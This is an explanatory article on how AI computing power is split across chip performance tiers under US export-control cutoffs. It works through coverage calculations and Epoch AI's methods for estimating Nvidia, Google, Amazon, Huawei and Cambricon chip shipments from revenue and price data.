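# How AI Computing Power Is Distributed Across Chip Performance Tiers

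## Performance cutoffs and the compute they cover

The distribution of AI computing power across chip performance tiers describes how much of the world's capacity for AI calculation is in the fastest chips, how much is in slower ones, and how those shares change as new models reach the market. A performance tier is a band of chips with similar performance per chip. The distribution matters chiefly to people who write or study rules for AI hardware, because such rules often apply only to chips at or above a stated speed, called the cutoff. Two quite different cutoffs can cover the same amount of computing power, and a small change to one of them can exempt a large share of the world's supply. The amount a cutoff covers depends on which chips have sold and in what numbers, so it can't be determined from the wording of the rule alone.

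### Accelerators and the need for a line

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the large parallel calculations needed to train and use AI. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most accelerators, makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips for video games. Google designs its TPUs and Amazon designs its Trainium chips mainly for their own data centres.

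Accelerators in use at the same time can differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, and much of that difference comes from age. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015 because of better architectures, denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic. At that rate, a new chip is six or seven times as fast as one released four years earlier. Older chips also stay in use for years, with a median gap of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

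Price and export rules account for some of the rest. Amazon's Trainium2 is about 66% as fast as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. But *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon only about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. Nvidia designed the H20, a downgraded relative of the H100, specifically to comply with US export thresholds, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

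To slow China's military use of AI, the United States requires export licences for faster chips. A government could also require makers of these chips to build in location checks or limits on what owners can do with them. Any such rule needs a line between the chips it covers and those it exempts, because every processor does arithmetic, including the ones in phones and game consoles. A line meant for AI chips can also cover others. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an ordinary central processor would need an export licence if it exceeded the US performance thresholds.

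The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, explained why it used more than one performance cutoff in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It put its strictest requirements on the most powerful data-centre chips and allowed an easier route for weaker chips that a well-resourced developer could still use to train large AI systems. It exempted slower chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so that the rule would not spread to consumer products as they improved. Setting a cutoff low adds paperwork and reduces trade. One commenter on the bureau's earlier rule estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, software and technologies.

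Regulators care about what a buyer will do with a chip. Speed is an imperfect proxy for that, but an exporter can check it on a data sheet before shipping anything.

### Operations, bits and H100-equivalents

Chip speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, though the term often includes whole-number arithmetic too. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations. The figures below are peak rates from specification sheets, which chips seldom reach in real use. FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, used in separate rules for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

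A chip's peak rate depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes, which is how many binary digits each number takes up. As a rough rule, halving the bit length doubles the rate. A cutoff in plain operations per second would therefore have to name a number format, or a maker could quote whichever one suited it. US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. The rate must be the one for dense matrices, which excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations where a chip can skip zeros.

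The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

A cutoff of 4,800 TPP, one of those in the US rules, equals about 0.30 of an H100 (4,800 ÷ 15,832). Claims about "the threshold" can differ because the rules have more than one. The H100 is 3.3 times the 4,800 TPP cutoff, but the Institute for Progress puts it at almost ten times the US limits. That figure fits a lower cutoff of 1,600 TPP, which applies to chips with high performance per square millimetre of silicon.

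Most estimates of the world's supply use the H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s on this scale and has a TPP of roughly 36,000. H100-equivalents and TPP are interchangeable for most chips because speed tends to double as bit length halves.

The conversion to TPP is only as accurate as the chip specification it uses. You et al. report ratings for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B that range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying these by 16 gives 4,480 to 6,400 TPP, so a cutoff of 4,800 would put some versions of the 910B below the line and others above it.

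### Coverage and its staircase

Coverage is the share of total computing power held in chips at or above the cutoff. Write *p* for the performance of one chip of a given model and *n* for the number of units of that model. For a cutoff *t*:

Coverage(*t*) = (sum of *p* × *n* over models with *p* ≥ *t*) ÷ (sum of *p* × *n* over all models)

The unit of *p* can be either TPP or H100-equivalents, as long as it is the same throughout, because it cancels. In practice, "all models" means tracked compute, which covers the chip lines from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei for which Epoch AI estimates sales.

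Take an invented market with three chips:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | TPP | Units | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3,200 | 10 million | 2 million |
| B | 1.0 | 15,800 | 3 million | 3 million |
| C | 2.5 | 39,600 | 2 million | 5 million |

The market holds 15 million chips, which together provide 10 million H100-equivalents of compute. A cutoff of 4,800 TPP covers chips B and C, which are a third of the chips but provide 8 million H100-equivalents, or 80% of the compute. Coverage stays at 80% if the cutoff rises to 10,000 or 15,000, because no chip's TPP falls between 4,800 and 15,000. At 16,000, chip B drops out, and the rule then covers 13% of the chips and 50% of the compute. Coverage stays at 50% until the cutoff passes 39,600, when it falls to zero.

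A graph of coverage against the cutoff is therefore a staircase that goes down from left to right. Each drop occurs at the performance of one product, and its height is that product's share of all computing power. A chip that sold in small numbers makes a step too shallow to notice. Moving the cutoff along a flat stretch doesn't change coverage unless a maker launches a chip there. Near a best-selling product, a small change in the cutoff or in the chip's listed performance can change coverage a great deal. Makers also respond to the cutoff. The computing power in each H20 that Nvidia sold was just below a cutoff and might otherwise have gone into a chip above it, so a staircase drawn from past sales describes a market that the rules had already changed.

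When a rule has two performance cutoffs, the share of computing power between them is the coverage at the lower cutoff minus the coverage at the upper one. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), US officials review applications to export chips below 21,000 TPP to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. In the invented market, the share between 4,800 and 21,000 TPP is 80% minus 50%, or 30%, all of it from chip B. For real chips, the difference is an upper limit on the share eligible for case-by-case review, because the rule also caps memory bandwidth and attaches conditions to each sale.

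Coverage, the share of total computing power that falls under a cutoff, equals the share of chips covered multiplied by the ratio of their average performance to the average for all chips. Because the covered chips are by definition the faster ones, coverage is never smaller than the share of chips. In the example, the covered chips average 1.6 H100-equivalents and the whole market averages 0.67, a ratio of 2.4, so a third of the chips provide 80% of the computing power.

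Real sales follow the same pattern, but less sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had made about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 but accounted for over 66% of their computing power, so the average Nvidia chip was about twice as powerful as the average rival chip. Both shares matter to a rule-maker because the effect on AI development depends mostly on computing power, while the work of licensing and inspection grows more nearly with the number of chips and sales. In the invented market, lowering the cutoff from 4,800 to 3,000 TPP would bring in the last 20% of computing power but triple the number of chips under the rule.

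### New shipments and the installed base

A coverage figure also needs to specify whether it refers to annual shipments or the installed base. Annual shipments are the computing power that makers sell or deliver in one year. The installed base is the computing power from all earlier shipments that remains in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an accumulated world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count of 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, covers only shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

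In Huawei's sales, the share of chips above a performance cutoff can differ greatly from the share of computing power those chips provide. The Ascend 910C is more than twice as fast as the 910B, and a cutoff of 10,000 TPP would fall between them. The unit and H100-equivalent figures below are the central estimates of You and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from those figures.

| | 910B: chips (H100-equivalents) | 910C: chips (H100-equivalents) | Chips covered | Computing power covered |
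|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 shipments | 400,000 (140,000) | 50,000 (40,000) | 11% | 22% |
| 2025 shipments | 200,000 (70,000) | 600,000 (460,000) | 75% | 87% |
| Both years together | 600,000 (210,000) | 650,000 (500,000) | 52% | 70% |

The same cutoff covers 22%, 87% or 70% of Huawei's computing power, depending on the period. The 2025 figure is uncertain. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected an even split of 350,000 chips of each kind that year, which would lower coverage to about 69%.

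Coverage of the accumulated stock is an average of the yearly figures, weighted by the computing power added each year. Recent years count most because the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. With steady growth at that rate, the latest twelve months account for about 60% of all computing power ever shipped, and the latest two years for about 84%. Coverage of the stock therefore follows coverage of new shipments fairly closely, with a lag.

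Epoch AI's estimates count all chips delivered, including some that owners have since retired and others not yet installed in data centres. Retired chips are mostly old and slow, so including them should make coverage look slightly lower than it is. Epoch expects the effect on the total to be small because shipments have grown so fast.

Which of the two figures matters depends on the rule. An ordinary export licence takes effect at the point of sale, so annual shipments matter. A requirement to build in location checks would likewise apply only to chips made after it came into force, and it would cover more of the base as new chips arrived. If it covered 80% of new computing power, at the growth rate above it would cover about 48% of the base after one year, assuming that nobody could add the feature to older chips.

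A rule on chip use can cover chips that have already been delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November, requires a licence when an overseas data centre that already has controlled chips starts renting "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

In that rule, "significant" is a cutoff on a whole cluster. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the cutoff as 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several that operators have linked to work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, or 2,500 chips rated at exactly 4,800 TPP. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest sites, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the start of 2026, which is some 870 times the cutoff.

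Buyers can get around a cutoff on single chips by buying many slower ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this workaround in 2023 by also testing performance per unit of chip area. A cutoff on the chips' combined performance addresses the workaround more directly, but only if slower chips count towards the total. They do not count in the November rule, which applies only to chips already covered by the per-chip cutoffs. If those cutoffs exempted the hypothetical chip A, a data centre could rent out 3,800 of these chips, totalling just over 12,000,000 TPP, without a licence.

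Sales estimates give the number of each chip model sold, so they can be used to estimate how much computing power comes from chips above a given performance cutoff. Measuring how much is in clusters above a given size would require a census of who holds which chips and where, which sales estimates don't provide.

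## Estimating chip shipments from revenue and prices

Few chip makers publish the number of chips they sell, so the unit count in the coverage formula is an estimate for almost every model. Epoch AI makes most of its estimates by splitting customers' spending on a maker's chips among the models, then dividing each model's share by its price per chip. An error in total spending changes the maker's estimated sales but not the mix of chips, while an error in the split moves estimated computing power from one performance tier to another and can change coverage even when the total is right.

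### Nvidia's revenue, product mix and prices

The calculation for Nvidia matters most, because Nvidia supplies most of the tracked compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's reported quarterly data-centre revenue. Nvidia separates this into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly accelerators and the servers around them. Compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year ending January 2025, and totalled another $111 billion over the next nine months. Compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, so Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware.

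Epoch next divides the revenue among chip models. Nvidia's flagship was the A100 until late 2022, when the Hopper generation (the H100 and later the H200) began to replace it. The Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) followed from late 2024. Nvidia doesn't regularly report sales by model, but its executives describe the mix when they present quarterly results. For example, they said in 2023 that A100 revenue was falling, and in 2025 that Blackwell had reached nearly 70% of compute revenue. For the chips Nvidia designed for China, Epoch also uses China's share of Nvidia's sales.

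Epoch then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price, drawn from press reports and analysts. The ranges are fairly wide:

| Chip | Period | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
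| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The method requires Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which can differ from the price of a chip alone. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue also includes revenue from the other parts. One estimate put the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above the price of its chips. Most H100 buyers bought their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so Epoch thinks the extra parts made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

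The price of a Blackwell chip is harder to separate from the price of the equipment around it. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, and analysts' estimates for a rack of B200s range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately. Epoch first estimated $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

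### One quarter in numbers

Nvidia's fiscal quarter from February to April 2025 fell in the middle of the change from Hopper to Blackwell. It also included the last H20 sales before the US government blocked them in April. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales, about 13% of compute revenue, which implies a total of about $35.4 billion. With Blackwell at 70%, about 17% remains for the H100 and H200. For each model:

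Chips = compute revenue × share of revenue ÷ price

For Blackwell, $35.4 billion × 0.70 ÷ $37,200 gives about 665,000 chips. The table applies the same formula to the other models, using the midpoint of each Epoch price range. Subtracting the small software share, which the formula leaves out, would lower every count by 1% to 5%. These results are calculated from Epoch's inputs and are not its published figures for the quarter.

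| | H20 | H100 and H200 | Blackwell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Price per chip | $11,400 | $25,600 | $37,200 | |
| Chips | 405,000 | 235,000 | 665,000 | 1,305,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.5 | |
| Total H100-equivalents | 60,000 | 235,000 | 1,660,000 | 1,955,000 |
| Share of chips | 31% | 18% | 51% | |
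| Share of computing power | 3% | 12% | 85% | |

A cutoff of 4,800 TPP would exempt only the H20 and cover 69% of the chips and 97% of the computing power. A cutoff of 21,000 TPP would cover only the Blackwell chips, which make up 51% of the chips and 85% of the computing power.

In this example, uncertainty about price affects the estimate of total computing power more than Blackwell's share of it. Epoch's price range for the B200 implies between 590,000 and 750,000 Blackwell chips. Total computing power then varies from about 1.8 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, but Blackwell's share stays between 83% and 86%. If the price is right but Blackwell earned only 65% of revenue, with the difference going to the H100 and H200, the total falls by just 2%, while Blackwell's share drops from 85% to 81%. Nvidia's remarks about its product mix are therefore at least as important for estimating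 coverage as the price reports.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October. To get calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This is harmless when the product mix is stable, but it can put some of a new generation's sales in the wrong year. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips between November 2024 and January 2025. A constant rate places two-thirds of that, or nearly 200,000 chips, in 2024. If sales rose quickly during the quarter, as they usually do after a launch, more of the chips belong in 2025.

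### Comparison with Nvidia's own count

Unit totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a direct check of Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025, Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip as a GPU, so the second figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense. For the same period, Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% more than Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% fewer.

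The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch knew Huang's figures when it set its Hopper prices. Huang gave revenue of $100 billion for the 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch's own split of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Epoch therefore uses higher prices, averaging close to $30,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a similar adjustment in January 2026. After fixing a bug that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high, Epoch got more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so it raised its price assumptions. Blackwell is a more independent test, and Epoch's estimate is further off there.

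Epoch may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain some of the missing Blackwell chips. Cutting the Hopper estimate to 4 million chips would free about $9 billion, enough for about 235,000 Blackwell chips, but that is only about half of the 460,000 missing.

Prices could account for the rest. Epoch used the prices of chips sold in racks, but some customers bought cheaper standalone B200s and B300s, or the B100, a less powerful Blackwell chip. At the middle of Epoch's price ranges, its 2.54 million Blackwell chips cost about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. The same money would buy 3 million chips at about $33,000 each, within the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang gave for a single B200 in 2024. Rounding is a less likely explanation. Epoch's estimate equals about 5 million GPUs as Huang counts them, so he would have had to round up, and Epoch argues that the head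 of a listed company would be more likely to round down.

How much the difference between the two counts affects coverage depends on the cutoff. If a Hopper chip counts as one H100-equivalent and a Blackwell chip as 2.5, Epoch's counts total 10.7 million H100-equivalents, with 60% in Blackwell chips, and Nvidia's total 11.5 million, with 65% in Blackwell chips. A rule with a cutoff of 21,000 TPP would cover Blackwell chips but not Hopper chips, so its share of this computing power would be about five percentage points higher with Nvidia's figures. A rule with a cutoff of 4,800 TPP would cover both generations in full, whichever counts are used.

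### Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and Broadcom's accounts give only indirect evidence. Broadcom reports a single figure for AI chip revenue, which covers both custom accelerators and networking products and includes sales to customers other than Google. In 2025 this revenue was about $20 billion. Broadcom's executives have said that accelerators make up about 65% of the total, or $13 billion, and Epoch attributes roughly 90% of that to Google. By this estimate, Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

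There are no published TPU prices to divide this by, so Epoch estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The production cost covers the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. Epoch thinks that about 60% of the selling price is profit, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for:

$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $2,500

Its central prices are $2,700 for the TPU v5e (a small chip for running trained models), $4,100 for the v6e that succeeded it, and $12,000 for the TPU v7. One research firm estimated $8,000 for the v7, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money, but two other reports put the price at $12,000 and $13,000.

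AMD's accounts have a similar problem, since its data-centre revenue combines Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors. AMD said Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024, which gives Epoch a firm figure for that year. For 2025, Epoch had to infer the split from AMD's comments on demand and export controls.

Amazon rents out the computing power of its Trainium chips rather than selling them, so it reports no chip sales for Epoch to divide by a price. Epoch instead relies on a statement in Amazon's February 2026 results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The word could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running, and Amazon gave no exact date for the count. Epoch suggests that these ambiguities add an error of perhaps 10%. It uses an analyst firm's chart of Trainium production to spread the total over 2024 and 2025. Epoch leaves out the newer Trainium3,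 which became generally available in December 2025, because it has too little information on volumes.

For Huawei, Epoch compares other analysts' counts and picks a central figure. The analysts disagree most about 2025, for which Epoch uses 800,000 Ascend chips, close to the estimate of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain, whereas Huawei had relied on imported silicon and memory.

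Epoch now also tracks Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that, unusually, publishes its unit sales. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, but that total includes small processors for other devices. Epoch calculated from the 2024 accounts that these small chips sold for about 471 yuan each. It then divided 2025 revenue from these chips by that price to estimate that Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them, which leaves about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

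The unit count for the Siyuan 590 is therefore more certain than the chip's speed. The 8-bit rate that Epoch uses, 512 trillion operations a second, gives a TPP of about 4,100. A reported 16-bit rate of 345 trillion gives about 5,500, which is above the 4,800 cutoff. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, all the Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 equal only about 29,000 H100s, so the effect on world coverage is negligible for now. It could grow, since Cambricon's reported target for 2026 is 500,000 chips.

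### Errors that move computing power between tiers

Epoch counts H200s together with H100s because Nvidia never reported them separately. This simplification has little effect on coverage. The H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80) but the same peak rate, so each chip of either type counts as one H100-equivalent. The grouping does slightly affect the total, because Epoch estimates that the extra memory could add $4,000 to the price. If it does, a larger share of H200s means fewer Hopper chips for the same revenue. The grouping would matter more under a rule that set its cutoff by memory.

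Epoch's estimates overstate coverage because they include revenue from the L40 in the H100 total. The L40 is a slower data-centre chip that Nvidia released in early 2023. Epoch found little information about its sales and set them to zero. On Nvidia's specifications, the L40 has a TPP of about 2,900, below the 4,800 cutoff, while the H100 is far above it. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. That would be 5% to 8% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024, enough to overstate H100 sales by 65,000 to 100,000 chips. L40 sales might also explain part of the gap between Epoch's figure of $126 billion for Hopper and Huang's $100 billion, though Epoch finds it hard to believe that L40 sales came close to $20 billion.

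The mix of TPU versions is a larger source of error. Google and the press have revealed little about it, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with people who know the TPU business. The versions also differ greatly in computing power per dollar. On Google's specifications the v5e is about 0.2 H100-equivalents and the v6e about 0.93. At Epoch's prices, $1 billion buys either of the following:

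| | Chips | H100-equivalents | TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 370,000 | 74,000 | 3,200 |
| TPU v6e | 244,000 | 227,000 | 14,700 |

If Epoch assigns to the v6e $1 billion that Google actually spent on the v5e, it counts a third fewer chips but three times as much computing power. It also counts all of that computing power as above a 4,800 TPP cutoff, although the v5e is below it. Google replaced the v5e with the v6e during 2024, so misdating the changeover by a few months noticeably changes that year's coverage.

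The number of older Amazon chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, is also uncertain. Epoch estimates 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. Each is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, which puts it in the lower tiers, below 4,800 TPP. Even a million of them would provide less than a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's custom chips, so the fivefold uncertainty in units has only a modest effect on coverage.

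### The revisions of 2026

Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates on 29 January 2026, after experts advised it that Google switches production to new versions faster than it had assumed. In the new model, v5e production ends by the end of 2024 and the v6e is dominant by early 2025. The model also assumes a lower profit for Broadcom, which reduces the estimated TPU prices. According to Epoch AI, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5.28%, their total cost by 2.73% and their computing power by 36%. The average TPU in the estimates therefore became about 29% more powerful.

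The estimate for Trainium2 changed on 23 March, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. You and colleagues based the original figure on two large campuses that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. They counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips there as of January 2026, including a million that Amazon had said it would have online in Indiana, and assumed that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips. Amazon's statement showed that the total was only slightly larger than their count for the two campuses. Epoch later put the campuses at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, with about 714,000 of them in Indiana.

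The cut to the Trainium2 estimate removed about 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the 15 million in Epoch's first published total. A Trainium2 has a TPP of about 10,400, so it counts as covered at a threshold of 4,800 TPP but not at 21,000. The cut therefore slightly lowered coverage at 4,800 TPP and raised it at 21,000.

Epoch had recorded no further changes to its method as of June 2026, but new products have since made the inputs harder to estimate. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom made its first production shipments of a new Google chip, the TPU 8i, and of a chip for OpenAI in the quarter to 2 August. Epoch now has to separate out one more large customer's share of Broadcom's revenue and add another version to the TPU mix.

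The latest TPU estimate shows how much total computing power depends on the mix of chip versions. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) puts third-quarter shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, 65% more than in the second quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. A TPUv7 provides only 2.3, so the estimate must include a faster version.

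Nvidia is making a similar change. It has begun to ship Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter. A revenue-based method counts a chip only when its maker records the sale.

### Error ranges

Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a 90% interval. It calculates these intervals by repeating each estimate many times, drawing prices, revenue shares and other inputs at random from their ranges. It says most intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central figure. Its January 2026 sales table, part of which appears in *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, lists 215,200 A100s for the third quarter of 2022, with an interval of 165,507 to 279,450. For the next quarter, it lists 20,656 of an early TPU, the v4i, with a proportionally wider interval of 12,558 to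 31,242.

Coverage is less sensitive to errors than the counts are. Suppose the true computing power above a cutoff is 1.5 times the estimate, and the estimate for computing power below the cutoff is correct. If estimated coverage is 80%, the estimated ratio of covered to uncovered computing power is 4 to 1. The true ratio is then 6 to 1, so true coverage is 86%. If the true computing power above the cutoff is instead the estimate divided by 1.5, true coverage is 73%. When estimated coverage is 50%, the same errors give 60% and 40%, so coverage estimates are least reliable where a cutoff divides the market about evenly.

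The split between chip versions can be much less certain than a maker's total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset on chip components gives 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The interval for the v6e is 29,000 to 229,000, a factor of eight, and the interval for the v7 is 232,000 to 399,000. A cutoff of 21,000 TPP would fall between the two versions, with the v7 above it. At the central estimates, the v7 accounts for about 85% of the quarter's TPU computing power. Combining the low end for one version with the high end for the other puts that share between about 71% and 97%.

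Epoch's intervals also depend on its assumptions, and they are probably too narrow where it has had to choose between conflicting sources. The original range for Trainium2 was 2 million to 3 million chips, well above Amazon's figure. For Huawei in 2025, Epoch's interval is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, but Bernstein's counts for that year, converted at Epoch's chip ratings, come to about 390,000.

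### Packaging, memory and other analysts' counts

Component supply limits how many chips makers could have produced. Most leading accelerators need a packaging process called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calculated how much packaging and memory its estimated chip counts would require, included chips that had been produced but not sold, and compared the totals with estimates of world supply.

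By this calculation Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90% of HBM by value. If Epoch's counts for all four were 20% too low, the true number of chips would have needed about 109% of the packaging available. A large undercount for the year is therefore unlikely, unless TSMC had more capacity than analysts thought. An overcount is harder to detect, because the capacity left over could have gone to other chip makers or stood idle. Estimated packaging use came closest to the limit in the first quarter of 2025, when it reached 99% of supply.

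Other analysts' figures for packaging are mostly close to Epoch's:

| Use of CoWoS packaging | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 wafers | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 wafers | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 wafers | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 wafers | 96,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 wafers | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |

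JP Morgan's figures for Broadcom may include chips for other customers, such as Meta, which would explain some of the difference. The research firm TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch's estimate of 69%.

These comparisons test the number of chips much better than their distribution across performance tiers. An H20 and an H200 use similar amounts of silicon and packaging, yet the H200 counts for more than six times as much computing power. If Epoch had mistaken 100,000 of one for the other, the packaging figures would hardly change. Analysts cited by Reuters provide a better check on the H20, estimating that Nvidia shipped about 1 million of them in 2024. Epoch's revenue share and price for that year give about 1.1 million.

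The component estimates also include chips that are missing from the sales data. The April 2025 export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it couldn't sell. Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. Those H200s equal 3% to 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts as sold through 2025. If Nvidia sells them later, they will appear as new shipments in a year when Blackwell chips make up most of its production.

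## 2022 to 2024: the A100 and H100 years

Nvidia's A100 supplied nearly four-fifths of tracked compute in 2022. Its TPP of 4,992 was only 4% above the main US export cutoff of 4,800, so most of the market was barely above the cutoff. The margin widened during 2023 as the H100, which was more than three times as fast, replaced the A100. In each year from 2022 to 2024, a cutoff of 4,800 TPP covered between about three-quarters and 95% of new computing power. Much of that range exists because the sales estimates leave out some makers and months.

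### The October 2022 cutoffs

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first cutoffs for AI chips on 7 October 2022, and they took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate was the total in both directions over all the chip's connections, excluding traffic between the chip and its memory.

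The bandwidth condition reflects how developers train large models. They split the work across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and chips with slow connections are idle more of the time.

The rule's wording blocked some easy ways around it. The rule used the highest speed that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. The bandwidth condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 gigabytes a second, so a software limit that a buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip. The rule also applied to computers containing a controlled chip and to chips that foreign factories make with US technology. That last provision matters a great deal because TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan.

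The A100 barely met both conditions. Its NVLink connections to other GPUs carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second give it the TPP of 4,992. The bureau probably chose its thresholds with the A100 in mind, since Nvidia had only just begun to ship the H100.

The same rule also set a much lower cutoff of 8 trillion operations a second at any bit length, or 150 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. An H100 can perform about 250 times that many operations a second. Every accelerator in Epoch AI's estimates is above this cutoff, but exceeding it triggered a licence requirement for only a few destinations, such as Iran, North Korea and Syria.

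Another provision restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, defined as systems capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's specifications, about 5,100 A100s would reach that speed. Slower parts could also need a licence if they were for such a system. One commenter warned that this could include a standard laptop, in an objection the Bureau of Industry and Security published a year later.

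The Bureau of Industry and Security expressed the expected reach of its chip controls in licence applications rather than chips. It estimated that the new requirements for advanced chips, and for computers containing them, would bring 1,600 extra applications a year, out of 1,700 for the whole rule. Because an application can be for one server or thousands of chips, this figure gives little idea of how much computing power the bureau expected to cover.

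### The October 2023 revision

In late 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition and added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Under the 2022 rule, a maker could exempt a chip by bringing it below either the performance or the bandwidth cutoff. The new rule restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new density threshold.

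The density thresholds apply only above certain levels of TPP, and the revised rule sorts chips into two groups:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter controls | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter controls | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
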